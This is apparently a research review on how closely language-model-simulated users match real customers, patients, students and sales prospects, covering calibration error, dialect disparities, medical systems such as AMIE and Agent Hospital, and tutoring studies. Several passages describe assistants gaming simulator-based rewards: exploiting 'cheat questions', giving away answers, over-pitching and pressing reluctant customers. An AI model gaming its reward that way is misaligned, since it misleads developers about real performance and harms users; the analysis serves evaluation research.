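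The average can also hide larger errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o play both customer and assistant five times on each task, then sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. But on the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

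Expected calibration error keeps such errors from cancelling. Researchers originally used it to check whether events that a model considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Here it compares success rates with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty:

ECE = Σ w_b × |simulated success at level b − human success at level b|

where w_b is the share of conversations at that level. The two levels above have differences of 30.8 and 21.0 points. If the conversations were spread evenly over the six levels, those two would contribute (30.8 + 21.0)/6, or 8.6 points, to the total. The whole calibration error for participants in the United States was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the averages.

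Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five attempts are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. A task that the assistant solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts and landing in the hardest level. The assistant would then do better on average in a second set of conversations, whether with people or the simulator, which would make the simulator look too pessimistic. In the easiest level, the same effect would make it look too optimistic. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks with a less polite simulator, 11 of the 18 changed level. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

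The assistant's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model playing the customer. Success ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the tasks during training.

### A larger gap in newer figures

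*MIMESIS* reported a wider gap in October 2026. The assistant succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench conversations when three frontier models played the customer, and in 63.6% when people did. The paper names GPT-5.5 as the assistant in both cases.

However, Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6%, with participants who talked to GPT-5.2. *MIMESIS* describes no new τ-bench study with people, and its human reference values for behaviour match those of Zhou and colleagues. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which reuses 483 of the human conversations, also pairs them with GPT-5.2. The human figure was therefore almost certainly measured with the older assistant. If so, the gap of 19 to 21 points reflects both the change from people to simulators and the change to a newer assistant, and nobody can say how much each contributes.

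The same problem affects the simulators that looked accurate. *MIMESIS* found that purpose-built simulators, including its own, gave success rates within 10.3 points of the human figure, and treated this as a sign of good calibration. But if GPT-5.5 would succeed with, say, 75% of people, a simulator that lowers its success rate to 64% makes the tasks too hard.

Comparisons among the simulators don't have this flaw, because they all faced the same assistant. Its success rate ranged from about 48% with two small Qwen models that weren't specially trained to act as users to 84% with one frontier model. Changing the simulated customer moved the score by more than 35 points, which is more than many developers would expect from replacing the assistant.

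### Which people the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each combination of age group and dialect or country. Their American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has its own grammar and vocabulary. Participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34.

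| Participants | Assistant's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| of whom aged 55 or over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| United States, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| of whom aged 55 or over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the assistant's odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high with speakers of Standard American English as with AAVE speakers. The difference reached 19 points among people aged 55 or over, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

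On these tasks, the simulated average of 50% happens to match the result for speakers of Standard American English but overstates the result for AAVE speakers by more than 10 points. A company that tested only with the simulator would miss this disparity.

The cause is less clear. The two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. With AAVE speakers, the assistant more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%), which could mean it misunderstood them. But dialect and race coincided completely in this sample, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

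Smaller differences in the last column deserve less weight. Forty people doing four tasks each provide only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. Because calibration error adds up absolute differences, random variation always raises it.

### When the simulated user also gives the score

Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues rated the assistant after each conversation. The researchers then had AI models rate the same conversations from transcripts, and looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was near the average. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant higher than participants did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for human-likeness and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. It rated task completion slightly lower, by 0.15 points.

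The database check also agreed poorly with people. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Since 63.6% of conversations scored 1, participants disagreed with the check on about 127 of 180 failures and 104 of 315 successes, or nearly half of all conversations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check measures something almost unrelated to what customers value.

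Some of the disagreement arises when company policy rules out a refund. If the assistant explains this correctly, the customer may report that the task failed, while the check rewards the assistant for leaving the records alone. Such conversations scored 1 on the check in 81% of cases. Customers can also be wrong. Someone whose refund went to the wrong card may leave happy and find out a week later, so neither score can replace the other.

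### Comparing assistants with simulated users

Both of these studies had people use a single assistant, so they don't show whether simulated users would rank several assistants correctly. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared nine assistants in *SimulatorArena*. They paid 107 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to work with an assistant on a maths problem or a document. Participants chose a problem or topic that interested them, talked to one of the assistants and rated it from 1 to 10. The 909 conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average.

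The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user with the same assistants. When it was told only to play the user and to think before writing, it wrote messages of about 90 words in the maths sessions, where people wrote 16. A second version also received a profile of the person it was imitating, which could cover what the person understood about the problem, their preferences for the document, their writing habits and how they gave feedback. With the best profile for maths, its messages shrank to 24 words.

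GPT-4o also rated the resulting conversations. Dou and colleagues measured agreement with people using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings that is 1 when they are identical. They calculated it over 27 groups of conversations, one for each pairing of an assistant with one of three difficulty levels or one of three document types.

| Conversations that GPT-4o rated | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
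|---|---|---|
| The original ones, with people | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated, with the best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Simulated, without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The first row shows how well the judge agrees with people when the user in the conversation is real. In the other rows, the user is simulated too. The best profile recovered most of the agreement that the simplest simulator had lost in maths tutoring, but less than half in writing.

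These results are encouraging, and the conversations cost around 10 cents each instead of $5 or $6. But GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. The profile would show, for instance, that a student had struggled with a particular concept, or how much a writer had pushed back. A developer testing a new assistant has no record of how the person will behave with it. Profiles from older conversations may still help, but the study doesn't show whether they would help as much.

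Averages over groups are also easier to predict than individual experiences. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of participants who had worked on the same kind of document topic with the same assistant, and 41.9% of these pairs differed by more than one point in their rating of the interaction. In 35.3% of the comparable maths pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. A correlation of 0.77 across groups is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can predict how a particular student will do.

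A bad assistant may be easier to spot than the best of several good ones, as the *AutoSim* rankings also suggested. In the human ratings for writing, all the assistants scored about the same except two small Phi-3 models, which scored lower. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 got interaction ratings for writing between 8.8 and 9.1, and the other, a Phi-3 model, got 5.6.

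### Combining the measures into one index

To compare simulators overall, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 covers communication style, such as politeness and message length. D2 measures how much information customers give and how early. D3 covers how they express uncertainty and ask questions, and D4 measures how often they show frustration, make accusations or change approach. ECE is the calibration error in success rates, written here as a fraction. Eval is the agreement between the model's ratings and people's, calculated as 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

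Each of the first four parts averages the scores for several features. A feature's score is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient of the simulator's rate M and the human rate H, 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H). It is 100 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one of them is zero. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives 100 × 2/30, or about 7. The politeness rates were 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, which gives about 48. The coefficient compares only overall rates, so a simulator could score 100 on politeness even if it were polite at different moments than people are.

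Comparing the groups of participants with one another gives the human score.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| D2, information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| D3, clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| D4, reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Eval, agreement of ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
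| ECE (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators at 76.0, well below the 92.7 for people. The human Eval score of 97.4 looks too high, because it implies that different people's ratings differ by less than 3% of the scale, while Dou and colleagues found wide disagreement. Even if it were 20 points too high, correcting it would lower the human index by only about 3 points, and most of the gap would remain.

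Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes less like a person than the other two, and its index is among the lowest of the general-purpose models, but its calibration error is the same as the one between groups of people. A developer who only needs an accurate success rate might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, though they would not choose it based on the index. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

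More capable models aren't reliably better at simulating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only in the GPT family. When the researchers replaced the assistant with Gemini 3.1 Pro and retested five simulators, the simulators' ranking stayed nearly the same, but the researchers didn't recruit people to talk to the new assistant.

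Asking the simulator to behave more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

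When Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use polite words only once or twice per conversation, calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans. Some of these differences could be noise, since there were only 18 tasks, but neither adjustment reduced the error for every group.

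### What assigned goals leave out

The participants in the τ-bench studies were paid to seek a refund for an air purifier they didn't own. Their instructions told them what to ask for and often what to accept instead. These experiments can show how people express and pursue an assigned goal, but not what customers would ask for on their own, whether they would accept an offer with their own money at stake, or when they would give up.

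The instructions also affect how people behave. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had to rewrite the tasks of τ-bench's successor before people could do them, because the originals specified the customer's emotions, listed every identifier at the start and revealed the intended solution. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality traits from their tasks for a similar reason, though they still supplied the customer's opening line. Less prescriptive instructions make behaviour more natural but increase the risk that two participants are no longer attempting the same task.

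Payment may distort the comparison in either direction. People who want to finish and collect a fee have a reason to keep their messages short, so real customers may write more than these participants did. Real customers may also be angrier, because they lose money if they are refused a refund. Participants in *SimulatorArena* picked their own problem or topic and probably cared more about the result, but they were also paid, at an hourly rate, and none of them was studying for an imminent exam.

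The limits Zhou and colleagues list for their study include role-playing and a mostly English-speaking American sample. They also caution that the gaps they found may not extend to coding, research or clinical conversations, each of which needs its own comparison with people.

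## Tests with simulated patients, students and professionals

Medical schools used imitation patients long before language models existed. In 1963 Howard Barrows, at the University of Southern California, trained someone to present the history and symptoms of a paralysed patient with multiple sclerosis. He also wrote a checklist so that the performer could assess the trainee afterwards. Such performers, now called standardised patients, follow a script, so every exam candidate meets the same case, and they often help with the grading. Canada added them to its medical licensing exam in 1993.

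Some difficulties with simulated users already existed with actors playing patients. An actor can't produce a heart murmur, and when a trainee asks for a blood test, some actors hand over a card with the result. Actors also pick up medical knowledge from the doctors they work with, so training programmes have to keep checking that they still sound like patients, and a language model starts with far more of that knowledge than an actor does.

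### The same chatbots with people and with simulated users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem, and whether simulated users would have predicted the result. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

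The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to it. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the three models the full scenarios directly. They then ran 300 conversations in which a prompted simulator played the patient, consulted one of the chatbots and answered the same two questions.

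| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a chatbot | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

Tests with simulated users therefore overstated people's success by at least 26 percentage points at naming a condition and 13 at choosing an action. The simulated users chose actions as well as the chatbots did without a user. People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition.

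Bean and colleagues looked for where the chatbots' knowledge failed to reach participants' answers. In 16 of the 30 transcripts they read closely, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and more of it came out later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their scores when tested alone. Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those participants listed in their answers.

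The chatbots caused some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

An overly optimistic simulator could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. Bean and colleagues compared human and simulated success rates across the ten scenarios for each chatbot. For the choice of action, the regression slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated users did 10 points better on a scenario, people did only 2 or 3 points better on average. For conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01.

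The slopes for actions are weaker evidence against the simulator than they seem. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the ten simulated conversations all gave the right action or all gave the wrong one, which can produce a low slope even when the simulator separates easy from hard scenarios perfectly. For example, if simulated users always succeeded on five scenarios and always failed on the other five, while people succeeded 60% of the time on the first five and 25% on the rest, the slope would be only 0.35. This doesn't explain the results for conditions, which showed no sign of a relationship between simulated and human success, although with ten scenarios per chatbot the margins of error are wide (the slope for GPT-4o was −0.01 ± 0.34).

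All three chatbots date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, so they lacked the fear and first-hand knowledge of someone with a terrible headache. Neither point explains why the simulated users' results differed from the participants', since both groups faced the same chatbots and scenarios.

### AMIE, trained with itself as the patient

Google's research system for medical consultations, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), learned partly from simulated patients. Tu, Palepu and colleagues had 89,027 transcripts of real clinic visits to train it on, but considered them insufficient because the visits covered too few conditions and the speech was full of slang, sarcasm, interruptions and implicit references (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024).

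Their alternative starts with the name of a disease. A search engine finds 60 passages about who gets the disease, its symptoms and its treatment, and AMIE turns the relevant ones into a description of a patient. AMIE then plays both the patient and the doctor, but has the description only when playing the patient. Another copy of AMIE decides when the consultation is over.

Another copy acts as a critic that knows the correct diagnosis and comments on the doctor's empathy, repeated questions and progress towards that diagnosis. The doctor then starts again with the same patient and can still see the earlier conversation. After two rounds of this, the improved conversation goes into the training data. The researchers fine-tune AMIE on the new data and repeat the loop with the updated model. Each pass produces 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

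Unlike customer service systems trained by reinforcement learning to raise a reward, AMIE learns by imitating its own corrected conversations. The fine-tuning covers both the patient's and the doctor's messages, so both sides of the simulation change with each pass.

The simulated patient is instructed to answer the doctor's questions honestly. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients didn't capture the full range of patients' backgrounds, personalities and motivations. The simulated consultations averaged 21 turns and the recorded ones about 150, though some of that difference must come from comparing typed chat with speech. Leaving slang and half-finished remarks out of the simulated consultations makes the training data cleaner, but a doctor has to understand them too.

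To show that the critic helped, the researchers had AMIE rate simulated conversations from before and after the critic's feedback, and AMIE preferred the later ones more often. They had checked AMIE's ratings against those of specialists, so this is better evidence than unchecked self-ratings, but it only covers conversations with simulated patients.

### From patient actors to a clinic

The *Nature* version of *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. In each scenario, a patient actor had one typed consultation with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

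The doctors were at a disadvantage because they rarely see patients by text chat. The trial also had no version of AMIE trained without simulated patients, so it can't show how much that training contributed. AMIE diagnosed about as well from the doctors' transcripts as from its own, which suggests that the training's contribution to interviewing may have been limited. AMIE's advantage over the doctors therefore came from interpreting the answers rather than asking better questions.

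The actors may also have made the interviews easy. According to the 2024 account, they were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who the researchers thought might describe symptoms in more detail and with more structure than real patients do. Members of the public in the British study, by contrast, often left out something important at the start. In a separate, fully simulated test for the *Nature* paper, AMIE handled many patient personalities well but made less accurate diagnoses when the patient had limited English.

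AMIE's first test in a clinic took place in Boston in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had 100 adults chat with it in the days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched. No supervising physician had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Supervisors added or corrected something three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

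Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of these cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinic sent AMIE's list to the treating doctor before the appointment. In 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so some of the agreement could reflect AMIE's influence on the doctor. Blinded evaluators found the doctors' plans for treatment and follow-up more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, and found no significant difference in safety.

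This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 without medical fine-tuning, so the Boston study doesn't test the self-play training. But the team did use AI-simulated patients, along with feedback from clinicians, to refine AMIE's instructions. The study shows that a system developed partly with simulated patients can take histories from real ones under supervision. It had no comparison group and excluded people who needed emergency care, had a mental health complaint or could only use a phone.

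Two people had to leave during their chats because the conversation turned out to involve pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. Both wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their appointment. A simulated patient with one disease and instructions to answer honestly would never do this.

Google has since developed a video version of AMIE. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) reports a trial of 300 consultations, again with actors as patients, in which evaluators rated this version on a par with primary care doctors. The AI patient used during development could speak but had no video, so it inserted descriptions of what it would have shown, such as a patient with Parkinson's disease holding up a sheet of "cramped, tiny script". Like the card an actor hands over, these descriptions test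 whether the doctor knows what a sign means but not whether the doctor would notice it. The developers tested perception separately with audio and video clips. A randomised study of AMIE with real patients across the United States was still under way in August 2026.

### Fifty thousand patients in one department

AMIE's loop was designed to improve a single consultation. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) simulated the whole course of an illness, from the first symptoms to recovery at home, in a virtual hospital with 32 departments. Language models play all the patients, nurses and doctors.

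The program picks a disease and generates a patient who has it. A language model, guided by a medical knowledge base, writes the patient's age, history, symptoms and test results. For shingles, it might create a 55-year-old man who once had chickenpox, because the disease is more common after 50 and in people with that history. The simulated doctor sees the history and symptoms, orders tests, and decides on a diagnosis and treatment.

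The model playing the doctor builds up two collections of text that it can consult, while the model itself never changes. The first holds cases it treated correctly, so that it can look up similar ones later. The second holds rules drawn from its mistakes. After a mistake, it compares its decision with the correct one, writes a rule to avoid repeating the error, and tries the same patient again with the rule. It keeps the rule only if the treatment succeeds.

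The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024) reported that the simulated doctors could treat 10,000 patients in a few days, which would take human doctors at least two years. In the respiratory department, diagnostic accuracy began at about 66%, rose quickly over the first 10,000 patients and then improved more slowly up to 50,000. For rheumatic heart disease, accuracy rose from 9% to 82%.

However, the same program generated the patients used for learning and for testing. If it tends to describe rheumatic heart disease in a particular way, the doctor can learn to recognise that description from a library of cases. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning how the simulator describes diseases, as in the voucher example, where the assistant learned what simulated customers would accept.

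At least some of what the AI doctor learned was useful outside the simulated hospital. Li and colleagues tested it on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and its accuracy on respiratory questions rose as it treated more simulated patients. On the full set, the system did better than other methods built on the same model, GPT-4o, without using any of MedQA's training questions.

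But exam questions come with the relevant facts already collected. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the same topics as their scenarios and found that the chatbots' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the chatbots. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) also cautions that success with simulated cases doesn't establish clinical validity.

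*AgentClinic* (2024) uses a similar arrangement for testing instead of training. According to *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024), the benchmark turns 107 MedQA questions into simulated patients for an AI doctor to interview, and adds 15 cases with images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It measures diagnostic accuracy and, when it gives the doctor or patient a bias, how the patient perceives the doctor. Interviewing the patient is harder than answering the original question because the doctor has to find out the facts. But the patient still supplies facts that an exam writer chose because they lead to the diagnosis.

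### Pretending not to know

A patient with a headache doesn't know which details matter. A model playing that patient often does, and its instructions can't remove the knowledge.

Researchers usually give the simulated patient only part of the case, so that it can't read out the diagnosis. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), which uses 214 MedQA cases, bases the patient's instructions on the history and symptoms and has another model handle test results. The model playing the patient can still work out the diagnosis and then mention a telling symptom, such as a stiff neck, that a frightened real patient would have left out.

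This may be why the simulated users in the British study chose the right action as often as the chatbots did on their own. They could fall back on their own medical knowledge if the conversation went badly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they named a relevant condition much less often than the chatbots did.

A doctor's questions can also expose weaknesses in a simulated patient. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) had simulated patients and doctors practise with each other so that both would improve. Even afterwards, the patients sometimes responded inappropriately to unfamiliar questions or to what the researchers call cheat questions. Training could reward an AI doctor for finding such questions if they lead to the diagnosis more quickly than a proper interview.

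The problem is more serious in teaching, because the tutor is supposed to reduce the student's ignorance. Suppose a simulated student is told to believe that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a common mistake from adding the tops and the bottoms. One tutor spends six messages explaining why the fractions need a common denominator. Another writes only "Are you sure?" The model playing the student could have given the right answer, 5/6, from the start, and either response may be enough for it to drop the mistake. If the reward depends on the student's final answer, both tutors get the same reward. Adding a small penalty for length would make training favour the tutor that gave no explanation.

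A student model that really can't solve the problem avoids some of this. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter tutor on conversations with a simulated student, played by a small model that failed many of the maths problems on its own. The tutor's reward depended on how often the student solved the problem afterwards, with an adjustable penalty if a judge found the teaching poor, for instance because the tutor had given away the answer. Trained without human-labelled examples, the tutor performed about as well as larger commercial models, including Google's LearnLM, which is designed for teaching.

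The penalty was necessary because a tutor can most easily raise a student's score by giving away the answer. The simulated student can also still read the conversation during the final test, so it can succeed by following the tutor's hints. Once the conversation is deleted, it does no better than before. A human student has to remember the method the next week and use it on a different problem.

A small model's failures may also differ from a child's. A child who thinks fractions are added by adding the tops and adding the bottoms will probably also say that 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6, and a good tutor can use that pattern to find the misconception. If a simulated student gets the second sum right, or gives an unrelated wrong answer, the tutor has no pattern to use. To be believable, mistakes therefore have to be consistent across problems and stop after explanations that would help a real student.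 Profiles like those in *SimulatorArena*, which recorded what a particular person had failed to understand, can specify the misconception, but the model still has to answer consistently with it.

### Pretending to know

Telling a model to play an expert such as a cardiologist can make it write like one, but doesn't add to its knowledge of cardiology. AMIE and Agent Hospital both get facts from other sources. AMIE uses web searches for its patient descriptions and gives its critic the diagnosis. Agent Hospital uses a medical knowledge base and compares the doctor's decisions with a stored answer.

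These additions help most when there is an answer to look up. A critic can't infer from a diagnosis of shingles which question an experienced doctor would have asked next, or when to stop asking. Tu and colleagues say the improvement their critic could bring to AMIE was limited by how well they could describe a good consultation and by the critic's ability to give useful feedback. The simulated doctors in *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* also struggled to ask questions as a skilled human doctor would.

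*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in the same virtual psychiatric hospital. Across five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than the strongest model designed for medicine, and experts scored 37 points higher. That experts outscored trainees, and both outscored the model, also gives some reason to think the simulation measures clinical skill.

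The best model, however, scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22). The models may be better at putting sympathy into words, as the patient actors' ratings of AMIE also suggest. But a psychiatrist who knows that the patient is a program has little reason to comfort it, so a simulated patient can make professionals look colder than they are with real patients.

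## Records of real conversations and real decisions

Researchers give recruited participants a goal to pursue, but a company's logs of past conversations come from customers who had their own goals, spent their own money and could leave at any time. Researchers can therefore use these logs to check whether simulated customers lose interest when real ones do.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested this with 2,790 conversations in which an AI sales assistant tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service to parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Payment records confirm that 793 of the parents paid. Chen uses the term decision fidelity for how closely simulated users match the way real people's willingness to act changes during a conversation. A simulator could copy a parent's vocabulary and typing habits perfectly and still have poor decision fidelity if it showed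 interest in an offer the parent would have ignored.

### Predicting the next message

Chen gave the simulator a real conversation up to a certain point, along with the family's profile (such as the child's age, education and income), and asked for the parent's next message. This method, called teacher forcing, allows that message to be compared with the one the real parent wrote in the log, since both answer the same sales assistant after the same history. If the simulated parent held a whole new conversation, it would soon be discussing something different from the real one, and the two would be difficult to compare.

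Chen made the comparison about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages in 374 conversations, 193 of which ended in a purchase. A model then assigned each real and simulated message to one of five stages, numbered by how close the parent seemed to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The measure is

depth bias = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message

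In one conversation, a real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting (stage 0), where the simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering (stage 3). The depth bias was therefore 3 − 0 = +3. If the labelling model rates both messages one stage too high, the subtraction removes the error. If the other two comparisons in that conversation had shown no difference, the conversation's average would be +1. Chen averaged these conversation scores separately for parents who eventually bought and parents who didn't.

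### Where refusals became questions about price

When Claude played the parent, the average depth bias was +0.09 for eventual buyers and +0.40 for non-buyers. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.14 to 0.46.

| Share of messages | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers: deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
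| Buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator mostly replaced refusals and small talk with deliberation. It didn't add made-up purchases, since the share of non-buyers' messages in the deciding stage stayed the same. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced almost the same biases (+0.10 and +0.43) when it played the parent.

The small average depth bias for buyers understates the simulator's error, because positive and negative biases partly cancelled out. The bias was +0.20 at the first comparison and +0.28 at the second, then −0.20 at the third, when many real buyers were ready to pay but the simulated ones were still considering the purchase. For non-buyers, the bias grew from +0.25 to +0.43 to +0.50.

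### Giving the simulator permission to lose interest

To reduce the bias, Chen told the simulator in 200 conversations that parents can be bored, impatient or evasive, and that it shouldn't feign interest to be polite. The bias for non-buyers fell to +0.10, but the bias for buyers went to −0.19, so the gap between the groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction made every simulated parent more reluctant, without teaching the simulator which parents should be. Chen's explanation is that chat models learn to be helpful and engaged, and that their training includes few examples of people losing interest. A better simulator would have to learn from real conversations that ended without a sale, or use a separate model of the customer's willingness.

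However, the simulator has no access to the real conversation's outcome, and this alone can produce a difference between the groups. Suppose that at some point half the parents write "Busy" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and do buy. Nothing in the conversation so far distinguishes the two halves, although real parents know things about their own intentions that the transcript doesn't contain. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for the non-buyers and −1.5 for the buyers, even though it got the mixture exactly right.

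The overall average is a fairer test. Buyers made up about half of the sample but only 28% of all 2,790 customers. When the groups are reweighted to match that share, the average bias is +0.31 for the original simulator and +0.02 for the instructed one, so the instruction removed nearly all of the average bias. The instructed simulator may still have been reluctant at the wrong moments, such as after a friendly exchange rather than a pushy one, which wouldn't show up in an average. Even so, the study is weaker evidence against prompting than Chen suggests.

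### What a sales assistant would learn

The original simulator's errors depended on what the sales assistant had just done. Chen used a model to label the assistant's previous move in 595 of the comparisons.

| Assistant's previous move | Parents considering: real | Simulated | Parents resisting: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
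| Pressing for a decision | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

These figures combine buyers and non-buyers, so the simulator's ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the errors.

Suppose a developer trains a sales assistant with this simulator and gives it a reward of 1 whenever the customer's next message shows they are considering the offer. A pitch would earn 0.75 on average in simulation but 0.45 with real parents. Reinforcement learning would make pitches more common, much as it did with vouchers in the earlier example. The assistant would also get too little practice with people who want to end the conversation, and might keep pressing them. The same could happen to an assistant that asks for donations or negotiates a price.

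A reward for completed purchases might be less misleading, since the simulator rarely went straight to buying. Chen did not run complete simulated conversations or train an assistant, so the size of the effect on training is unknown.

### People who leave without saying so

Every comparison in the matchmaking study involves a message that a real parent sent, so the study measures expressed reluctance but not silence, which is how many customers leave. Shopping logs record departures directly. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 31,865 Amazon sessions, each ending when the person either clicked to buy or closed the page. People left without buying in 86% of them.

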